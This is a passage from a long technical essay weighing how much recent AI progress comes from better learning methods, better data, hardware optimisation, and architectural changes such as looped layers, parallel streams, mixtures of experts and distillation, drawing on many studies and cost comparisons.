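The most detailed reply came from a user who wrote it largely with Anthropic's Claude. The user pointed out that the MIT ablations tested six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40, and listed 15 that recent Chinese models used. These included splitting a mixture of experts into hundreds of small parts, training the model to predict several tokens at once, and an optimizer called Muon, which the user credited with a factor of 2 by itself. One of the paper's authors answered that they knew about these methods, but the study covered only the years from 2012 to the first half of 2023.

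The total gain depends heavily on the average size of the innovations, not just their number. Forty gains of 5% multiply to 7, which is within Byrnes's limit, while forty gains of 20% multiply to almost 1,500. Both sides could therefore agree on the list of innovations and still disagree about the total by a factor of 200. However, Byrnes's allowance of a factor of 2 for everything untested looks low if Muon alone provides that much.

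The same user collected figures for chip utilisation in large training runs. Nvidia's Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, and Google's PaLM reached 46% on about 6,000 chips in 2022. In 2024, Llama 3.1 reached between 38% and 43% on 16,000 chips, and ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55% on 12,000 chips. Llama 4 reached 39% on 32,000 chips in 2025. The highest figure is less than twice the lowest.

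The user meant this as a criticism of the article's first version, which allowed a factor of up to 20 for optimisation. But the figures support the argument about double counting. Engineers at these companies worked a great deal on efficiency, and most of that work went into keeping utilisation steady as the number of chips grew. Byrnes adopted the point in his revision.

The user's other evidence was a comparison between Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, and two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matched their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute, and nothing in its published method obviously explained this. Byrnes replied that DeepMind might have had better methods or better-tuned settings, but that it also had about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation would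 count as a secret advantage. On this test, DeepMind seems to have been far ahead of what outsiders could do with public resources two years later. But this is only one test, and neither open family was an attempt to build a leading model.

Other users objected that Amodei had given 4 times a year as the rate "today", not for the whole period. The essay also applies it to 2023 and 2024, but to no earlier year. If methods had improved by a factor of 1.68 a year from 2020 to 2022 and by a factor of 4 a year in 2023 and 2024, the total improvement over those five years would be about 76 times, while a constant factor of 4 would give about 1,000 times. Progress may have sped up because far more people now work on it. One user also cited evidence of very fast recent progress, apparently MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, although that analysis measures how quickly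 the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

Byrnes changed his wording slightly but was not persuaded. He thought there had been many more easy improvements left to find in 2020, so a much faster rate today would surprise him. The objection seems stronger than he allows, because the essay applies the figure only to recent years. But even a total of 76 is far more than his estimate for the core learning method. Hardware and optimisation could explain part of the difference. Another user had assumed that compute multipliers obviously included better data, which could explain much of the rest, but Byrnes didn't think Amodei's wording supported this.

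### Matching GPT-2 for 1/600 of the cost

Byrnes checked his view against Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a small open program for training a chatbot from scratch. One of its aims is to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible on CORE, a combined score from 22 sets of questions. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the costs in a post that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year.

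Byrnes suggested this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Computing per dollar rises about 30% a year |
| Better learning methods | 5 | Part of the estimated total of under 10 since 2018 |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 | A guess, well below the ceiling of 20 for a careless early program |
| Better data | 8 | Selected educational pages in place of pages linked from Reddit |
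| All four multiplied | 600 | |

Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Better learning methods account for only 1.26-fold a year. If the breakdown is right, attributing the whole 600-fold saving to better algorithms overstates their effect by a factor of 120.

But Byrnes didn't measure any of the four factors. He chose plausible numbers that multiply to 600 and said he hadn't checked them in detail. A factor of 10 for learning methods and 4 for data would fit just as well. The example shows that his view is consistent with the known costs but can't show that Amodei's is wrong.

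Results on the same type of hardware are a better measure of software improvements. In 2024, Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. When he released nanochat in October 2025, it needed about 12 hours on the same kind of machine to do slightly better than GPT-2, as Willison noted in *nanochat* (2025). Three and a half months later, at the end of January, it needed 3.04 hours, making it almost four times as fast on the same chips.

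This is good evidence that a competent programmer's first version can leave room for a large gain. It is weaker evidence of new discoveries, because participants in the NanoGPT speedrun had already found many of the latest improvements. Both projects also work at a tiny scale. A nanochat run takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

The leaderboard in *nanochat* shows what small gains look like in practice. In early February 2026, Karpathy cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.91 with less precise arithmetic and a deeper network that he trained for slightly less than the ideal time. Three days later, a larger batch size brought it down to 2.76. Each step saved about 5%, like the gains in the arithmetic above. (Later work used AI agents to tune the program automatically.)

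Part of the first step was to enlarge the network from 24 layers to 26, which would not help a developer that wanted the best model of a fixed size. The extra layers would also make every answer require more computation.

The next entry, in March 2026, replaced the training text with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. This made training about 1.37 times as fast, compared with 1.10 times for the two earlier steps together. Some of the saving may have come from stopping closer to the target, because the final score was slightly lower. The old dataset was already far more carefully selected than GPT-2's, which makes Byrnes's factor of 8 for seven years of better data easier to believe.

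## The view that most of the gain comes from better data

Nanochat's switch to ClimbMix is a small example of progress through better data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that the whole field has improved in much the same way. Forecasters usually attribute any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain to "algorithmic progress." Millidge would divide this improvement between algorithms and data, and thinks data accounts for a large part of it.

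Millidge uses "better data" to mean text closer to the tasks developers want a model to do or, put cynically, closer to the benchmarks. Developers can get it by filtering web pages, changing the mix of subjects, having models write new text (synthetic data) or paying experts to write it. They also pay for practice environments, such as copies of popular websites where a model can learn to complete tasks.

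The main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 can probably still reproduce more obscure facts from old forum posts, but nobody tests for that. Millidge compares the models to two equally gifted children taking an exam, one with no schooling and the other prepared for it since birth.

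This example doesn't isolate the effect of text quality, because Qwen3's datasets were also bigger. A cleaner comparison would train a model of GPT-4's size on GPT-3's kind of data, but probably nobody has done this. Without that comparison, observers can easily credit scale or clever methods with an improvement that came from data. Spending on data is easier to see than its effect. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled and expert-written data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from the big AI labs. That is still much less than the labs spend on compute.

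Millidge does name some important changes in method. The biggest is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which led to today's reasoning models, although it also depends on having suitable problems. Smaller ones include the Muon optimizer and finer-grained mixtures of experts. Millidge admits to offering little detailed evidence and proposes training an old and a new architecture on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

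### Choosing text to match the test

There is good evidence that models have improved on benchmarks partly by preparing for them. Newer models seem to use their training compute more efficiently than older ones on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that old and new models followed the same scaling law when every model was given the same practice on similar questions before the test. They don't regard such preparation as cheating, because it doesn't involve the actual test questions. So much of the apparent gain in efficiency on MMLU came from practice at a type of question.

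*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study carried out largely at Apple, measured how much a developer gains by selecting training text to match the target tasks. The method compares a sample of 10 million web documents with practice questions from ten benchmarks and scores each document based on the question it matches best. A small classifier then learns to predict these scores for billions of other documents, and the developer trains only on the top-scoring 10% of the text.

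The study covered more than 500 models, each trained with between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Training on text selected this way was equivalent to using 4.7 times as much compute on unselected text, or 1.8 to 2.8 times as much on text chosen by the best existing filters. On one collection of text, the compute gain over no selection ranged from 10.4 times on easy science questions to 1.8 times on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

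Part of the improvement came from sacrificing other abilities. On 39 benchmarks that the selection had not targeted, the model averaged 44.2, while a model trained with a standard filter averaged 46.3. When the researchers targeted those 39 benchmarks instead, the resulting model scored 46.4 on them and still slightly beat the standard-filter model on the original ten.

In one set of runs, every model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. The model trained on text chosen for MMLU alone scored 53.0% on MMLU, while the one trained on text chosen for WinoGrande alone scored 27.7% on MMLU, close to guessing. Training on text chosen for all ten benchmarks at once gave an MMLU score of 48.9%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the combined selection gave 40.4%, compared with 48.8% for text chosen for TriviaQA alone. Gains from data can therefore add up across subjects,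 but a model with limited size and training doesn't get the full gain in each one.

Some models may also have been trained on the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found models that, before any post-training, could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. This can make a company's data look better than it is. But it doesn't explain the Apple result, because removing text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score by only 0.2 points.

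### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a small version of the test Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public body of text, or corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the later ones had better optimizers, activation functions and ways of tracking word order. The corpora ran from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's dataset of pages linked from Reddit and has only about 9 billion tokens. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its text was chosen from the whole web by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model's performance.

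Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, using the same tokenizer throughout, and looked for the best model size at each budget. Since losses aren't comparable across corpora, they measured each gain over the 2019 version on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
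|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |

The first two totals are for a budget of 10^19 FLOP, and the third comes from compounding the yearly rate over six years. By this measure, better data saved 3.24 times as much compute as better models did. The model gain of 3.7 is well below Byrnes's limit of 10 for core learning methods since 2018, and the data gain is somewhat higher than the factor of 8 he guessed for nanochat.

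Patel and Han also tested whether the gains from recipe and corpus depend on each other. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, using 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP per model. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes both noise and any interaction. They concluded that the gains are mostly independent, so a better recipe doesn't need a particular corpus to work.

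That conclusion is about scores, and compute savings combine differently. If the savings from the new recipe and the new corpus were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44, but the two together saved only a factor of about 15. Much of the compute saved by one seems to be compute the other would have saved anyway. An additive formula can also explain most of the variance when one factor causes most of the differences, as the data may have done here.

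Patel and Han caution that their largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. They carefully tuned only the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, so they think the model gain is less certain than its error bars suggest. They also note that the choice of benchmark affected the results. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The corpora might have ranked very differently on a programming test.

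They also thought that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As runs grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and moving data between them can take too long. Much architecture research has dealt with these problems, which hardly arise at 10^19 FLOP. The experiment also did not count the benefit of changes that make a finished model cheaper to run. The factor of 3.7 is therefore a poor measure of what architecture research is worth to a company building a frontier model.

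The experiment also didn't test newly written expert material or methods of making synthetic data, which are a large part of what Millidge had in mind. Most of its corpora are different selections from the same archive of web pages. Patel and Han's result is good evidence that selecting better web text helps small models a great deal, but it doesn't test the rest of his argument.

### Filtering in larger models

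Patel and Han suspected that selecting data matters less for large models, because a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text. The Apple study found a similar trend. With 10^20 FLOP, it was best to keep only the top 3% of the text, but with 10^23 FLOP, about 30%. This may be partly because a very selective filter removes variety. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concluded that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and that small collections of excellent text are too uniform to train on.

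In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether large models need filtered data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied five standard filters to it. They trained models on the raw sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave the lowest loss. For their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions looked likely to keep giving a lower loss than the raw text however long training continued.

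Mohri and colleagues estimated, from runs on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, that a developer would need about 10^30 FLOP before training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens beat training on a standard filtered version. That is about 2,000 times their figure for frontier training runs. The estimate extrapolates very far from small runs, and it covers only ordinary dense transformers without synthetic data or post-training. But it suggests that filtering helps a lot now and will help less as compute budgets grow.

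### Better text or better use of it

Some readers of Millidge's article thought that earlier research limited how much of the gain data could explain. The MIT study by Gundlach and colleagues had attributed a 6,930-fold gain to specific algorithms, out of an estimated total of about 22,000-fold, which seemed to leave a factor of only about 3 for data. One of the study's authors replied that the team had never claimed data made up the difference. Both figures are based on loss, which can miss much of the benefit of better data.

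Hans Gundlach, the study's lead author, had made a different objection in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), before Patel and Han published their results. He argued that much of the apparent gain from better data came from using data more effectively. His evidence was Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. By Karpathy's account, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and matched the smallest GPT-2 with fewer than 10 billion. FineWeb-Edu therefore looks 3 to 4 times as good as OpenAI's data when judged by the largest model, and about 10 times as good when judged by the smallest.

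But OpenAI had only a small dataset and probably went through it about ten times, while Karpathy trained his models on each page once. Karpathy also knew from the Chinchilla research how much text suited a model of each size. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by collecting more text of the same quality, avoiding the repeats and choosing the right amount. He estimates that better text alone saved a factor of 2 to 4. This figure is rough because published estimates of the number of repeats range from 12 to 100. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

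This objection applies less to Patel and Han's experiment. They looked for the best model size for every combination, so the newer corpora didn't benefit from a better balance between model size and data. Repeated text can't have mattered much either, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, less than one pass through OpenWebText. Their factor of 12 therefore seems to come mostly from the text itself, though it may partly reflect how well that text suits OLMES. Much larger runs would have to repeat OpenWebText, and the comparison would again mix the quality of the text with its quantity.

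Synthetic data also makes it harder to count the compute behind a model. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers synthetic data, together with distillation, the strongest part of Millidge's case. He gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the apparent gain of more than 30 times is too high. Some of the progress that people credit to data therefore comes from compute that a developer used earlier on a different model. Ho isn't convinced that data explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

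### Data as a secret

If Millidge is right, a company's most valuable secret may be a dataset. An employee could remember Amodei's "few lines of code" and take them to a rival, but could not do the same with the product of thousands of hours of expert work. A rival that heard about such data would still have to pay for its own. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that private data of this kind improves efficiency only for the companies that hold it.

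Data purchases can be very specific. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Many small gains could produce the best model this way too, because each data collection improves one skill and a competitor has to match a long list of skills.

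Patel argues in the same essay that data is nevertheless easier to copy than methods. A competitor can send a model questions through its public interface and train its own model on the answers. This form of distillation passes on much of what the experts taught the first model, without the competitor seeing their work. The competitor can't learn the architecture or training settings from the answers. Patel uses this to explain why open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. If hidden training tricks caused most of the progress, he argues, catching up would be harder.

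Competitors' ability to catch up quickly is weak evidence for this view, because they may also find the same tricks independently, as Amodei expects. Distillation is also limited, because a rival can't start until the model is available and learns only from the model's answers to the questions it asks. The company that paid for the data keeps its whole advantage until release and probably some of it afterwards.

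Better web text offers less of an advantage, because all the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are public. Any developer can get the 12-fold gain, so a company is ahead only if its private selection is better still. Expert data may also become harder to improve. Forethought argues that developers have so far raised the quality of their data towards the level of the best human experts. To go further, they would have to make better examples than any that exist, for instance by letting models think for a long time about each one. That takes a lot of compute, so the companies with the most chips would find it easiest to make the best data.

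## Methods that lower the loss of a model of fixed size

Better data improves a model without making it larger, but much of the gain is in the skills the developer chose the data for. Other methods are meant to reduce the size term of the scaling law, A/N^α, which is the part of the loss plateau that comes from having only N parameters. Several of these methods lower the plateau by doing more calculation with each parameter, so a company with more chips can make more use of them.

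### Using the same layers several times

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, and each token normally passes through the stack once. A looped model passes the token through some or all of the layers again, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both models run their whole stack of layers four times. The team started with eight passes, but training became unstable. The smaller model matched Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on a set of hard reasoning puzzles and beat it 82.4 to 59.6 on MATH500, a mathematics test. It lost 67.4 to 73.2 on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge.

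Ouro has about a third as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but it doesn't take less computation to run. Its four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with more than 5 billion. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the two models were trained on different data, and Ouro's last training stage included many questions with worked answers.

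Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Parcae*, training ordinary and looped transformers with the same number of parameters on the same data. The looped models repeated the middle third of their layers eight times. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and its score on CORE, the collection of question sets that nanochat also uses.

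| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, looped | Fall in loss | CORE, ordinary | CORE, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 0.120 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 0.086 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 0.046 | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 0.045 | 25.5 | 28.4 |

The looped model with 770 million parameters nearly matched the ordinary one with 1.3 billion on CORE. But repeating a third of the layers eight times multiplies the computation per token by about 3.3, so the smaller model needs roughly twice as much computation as the larger one.

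Prairie and colleagues also tested when looping is a better use of compute than more training text, if the model's size is fixed. With 10^18 FLOP, an unlooped model of 140 million parameters scored slightly higher on CORE than a looped one (7.9 against 7.6). Results were mixed with intermediate amounts of compute, and the looped model scored higher with 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP (16.2 against 15.0). With that much compute, the unlooped model is trained on more than 500 tokens per parameter, and extra text helps little at that point. The best number of loops rose from 2 to 10 over the same range of compute. Looping therefore suits a developer who has settled on a size and still has compute left.

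A developer who can choose the size should usually build a larger model instead. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models and fitted a scaling law that includes the number of loops, r:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ · N_loop)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters that each token uses once, and N_loop is the number in the repeated layers. A φ of 0 would mean that repeating a layer achieves nothing, and a φ of 1 would mean that using a layer four times is as good as having four separate layers. The fitted value was 0.46, so with four passes each looped parameter counts as about 1.9 parameters. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

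When compute was equal and model size could vary, the models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary ones. The gap was still 0.061 in a pair of runs that used about 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

The formula also separates improvements that lower the plateau from those that only speed up training. Developers often save compute by using only the last few loops to correct the parameters. In Schwethelm and colleagues' tests, this lowered the loss at a fixed compute budget because the saved compute was used to train on more text. But it also cut φ to 0.38, so each loop added less. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel streams of information from one loop to the next, lowered the loss too, and raised φ to 0.65. At that value, the looped model with 410 million parameters would perform like an ordinary one with about 700 million. This comparison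 may overstate the benefit of hyperconnections, because the ordinary models didn't have them.

### Running several versions of the input at once

A model can also do its extra calculation in parallel. Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, made P versions of each input by placing a different set of learned values in front of each copy. The same network processes all the versions at once, and a small extra network sets the weight of each prediction in the final average. Each version adds about 0.2% to the parameter count.

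They trained models with between 0.5 and 4.4 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens, with up to eight streams. The results fitted a law in which using P streams has the same effect as multiplying the parameter count N by (k ln P + 1), where k was 0.39 for Python code and 0.33 for the varied text of the Pile. Eight streams are therefore equivalent to 1.8 times as many parameters on code and 1.7 times on the Pile. Each doubling of P adds the same amount, about 0.27N for code, so each extra stream adds less than the one before.

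Parallel streams need about as much extra compute as looping for a similar gain. The looped model above gained a factor of 1.4 in effective parameters for roughly 2.4 times the compute. By Chen and colleagues' formula, parallel streams would gain a factor of about 1.3 for the same increase in compute. The difference means little because the experiments used different data and model sizes, but both methods clearly gain much less than a larger network would with the same compute.

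Parallel streams are more useful when memory is the limit. When a device serves one user, its chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, and it can do extra calculations with each one while it waits. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using eight streams added 1/22 as much memory and 1/6 as much delay as enlarging the model to get the same improvement. The benefit is smaller for a company that serves many users at once, because its chips are already busy calculating.

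Training with eight streams takes about eight times the compute, but a developer can avoid most of the increase by adding the streams late in training. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters in the ordinary way on a trillion tokens, then added the streams for a final 20 billion. It scored 38.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight streams and 28.7% with one. The scaling law came from fairly short runs, in which extra streams could have helped the model only by bringing it to the same loss plateau sooner. But this model had already seen over 500 tokens per parameter before it got its extra streams, and its loss still fell by a similar amount each time the number of streams doubled.

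### Changing how layers pass on their results

Some changes lower the loss without multiplying the amount of computation. In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. Attention residuals, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in 2026, let each layer calculate how much to take from each earlier output for every token. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 model uses a version that needs fewer computing resources. It groups the model's 93 layers into eight blocks and calculates how much to take from each block rather than each layer.

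*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a test of the block version on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.017, and the GSM8K score rose by 4.9 points. With the 2022 constants, the size term for a model with 10 billion parameters is about 0.16, so this change removed about a tenth of it. That is close to the effect of the imaginary trick that cuts A by 10%, which makes a model perform as if it had 1.36 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the constants come from other data and architectures, but it shows that a single published technique can have an effect this large.

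Competing designs change the same part of the network. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compared three of them with an ordinary transformer:

| Design | Fall in loss at the largest size tested | Average compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| mHC, a form of hyperconnections | 1.6% | 1.30 |
| Attention residuals | 1.8% | 1.35 |
| Multi-stream attention residuals | 2.7% | 1.58 |

*Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) describes another design with a gain of 1.30, measured on models with 70 million to 626 million parameters. The table compares designs trained on the same amount of text at each size, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain after much longer training. The gains in the table also don't multiply, since a developer would normally choose one of the designs.

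The inventors published these methods. The test in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* came from a different developer in the same year. A company that kept such a design secret would have an advantage of this size until someone else found something similar.

### Averaging models and distilling the result

In their experiments with 200 million tokens of text, described in the first section, Kim and colleagues developed a method that lowers a small model's loss without changing its design. They first strengthened regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, by using up to about 30 times the usual weight decay. With the usual weight decay, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it fitted the repeated text too closely, and the best loss they could reach was 3.75. With stronger weight decay, larger models always did better,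 and the loss approached 3.43.

Averaging several models lowered this limit, and making the averaged models ever larger lowered it to 3.17. These figures are for models of unlimited size, so they don't show where the loss of a model of fixed size levels off. An average of eight models also needs eight times the memory and computation of one. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified mathematical model of training on repeated data. In one case, five models, each half the size needed to fit the data exactly, beat every individual model from their own size up to twice that size. But the five together have 2.5 times as many parameters as the largest of those individual models.

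Distillation can give one small model most of the gain from averaging several. Kim and colleagues averaged eight models with 300 million parameters each, used the group to generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the group of eight and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. It was also below 3.43, the limit for a single directly trained model of any size. Distilling just one 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same size gave a loss of about 3.43.

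A fall of 0.21 at fixed size is very large, but the models had less than one token of real text per parameter, while current practice goes up to 2,000. At this unusually low ratio, the data term dominates the loss, so a method that gets more out of each token helps greatly. The experiment doesn't show that any of this gain would remain with plenty of text.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation doesn't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. The researchers trained small student models to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible next token. The student therefore also learns which wrong tokens were nearly right, which it couldn't learn from the text alone. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

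With a modest amount of text, student models learned faster by distillation from a good teacher model than from the text itself. With enough text or compute, ordinary training always matched distillation, and beat it unless the teacher was ideally chosen. A better teacher could produce a worse student, because a weak student can't imitate a much stronger model well. When the compute for training the teacher was also counted, ordinary training produced a better model for the same total compute.

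Distillation therefore mainly reduces the data term of the scaling law. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2,000 tokens per parameter, that term is only 0.014 to 0.045, depending on the constants, and distillation could remove no more than that. Reaching the plateau sooner still helps a company that already has a strong teacher and wants a family of smaller models. A company that could afford to train a very large model therefore has an advantage at smaller sizes too.

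### Total and active parameters

The effect of a mixture of experts on the loss depends on whether "fixed size" refers to total or active parameters. Such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs. The active count, which includes only the parameters used for one token, determines the computation per token, so training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, in floating-point operations.

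Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models that differed in sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive. When they fixed the training compute and let the total size vary, sparser models always had a lower loss. The best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. The extra parameters let the model learn more, and using less compute per token allowed training on more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new experiments at five compute budgets.

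The result changes when the total number of parameters is fixed. A sparser model then uses fewer of them on each token, and beyond some level of sparsity the loss rises again. The best sparsity was higher for larger models, but for a given total it fell as the training budget grew, so the best model used more of its parameters on each token. Extended to unlimited training, this trend suggests that the best model with a fixed total would be dense, although Abnar and colleagues didn't train models for long enough to test that.

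A mixture of experts probably has a lower loss plateau than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but a higher one than a dense model with the same total. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, with 389 billion parameters of which 52 billion are active, should be much better than a dense model with 52 billion and, after very long training, worse than a dense model with 389 billion. Whether a company has the best model of its size can therefore depend on whether size is measured by active or total parameters.

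In Abnar and colleagues' tests of reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss, probably because sparser models do less calculation on each token. Letting models write out their reasoning helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, which fits this explanation.

DeepSeek has separated memory from calculation further with a method called Engram, in which the model uses the last few tokens to look up stored values in a very large table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that the loss kept falling along a power law as the table grew, with no extra calculation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in such tables. Because the preceding text determines which entries the model will need, the system can keep the tables in a computer's ordinary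 memory and fetch entries in advance. That memory is much cheaper than the fast memory on AI chips, so a parameter in a table costs far less to run than one in a layer.

### How much a parameter can store

These methods don't settle whether a model of fixed size has a minimum loss that no method could get below. The answer depends partly on how many facts the model can hold, because predicting text often requires knowing facts, such as the name that follows "the capital of Mongolia is".

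*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on artificial facts, so that the amount of information in the text was known exactly. Well-trained models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after each parameter was compressed to 8 bits. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Labelling each training document with the website it came from let models store considerably more, because they learned which sites were rich in facts.

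Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which contains no patterns, so the models could predict it only by memorising it. The amount memorised grew with the amount of data until the models reached capacity. On real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead.

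Both numbers depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with a different family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. It measured how much the models stored, which may be less than the most they could store. But all three studies found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count.

Even the highest figure is small compared with the training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could memorise about 1.5 trillion bits, or less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. A model has to use most of its space on patterns that help with many texts and leave out most rare facts. This limits how far the loss can fall, because a model can't predict facts it can neither store nor work out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that storing every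 fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

No comparable limit is known for reasoning. A rule such as how to add two numbers takes little space, and a model can apply it to any number of cases. A better network might use the same stored rules more effectively, and looping, or running the same layers several times, seems to do this. Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, showing them each person's details 1,000 times, and found that looped and unlooped models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. They then tested arithmetic, using problems with up to 24 operations that the models had to solve without writing down any steps. A three-layer network run four times solved 92.2% of them, compared with 11.0% for the same network run once and 34.8% for an unlooped network with 12 separate layers.

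A likely explanation is that some answers require several steps in order. To name the teacher of someone's instructor, a model must first identify the instructor and then look up that person's teacher. An ordinary transformer may identify the instructor only in a late layer, after the layer that stores the teacher's name has run. A looped model runs that layer again. Looping doesn't change how much space the facts take up, but it lets the model combine more of them.

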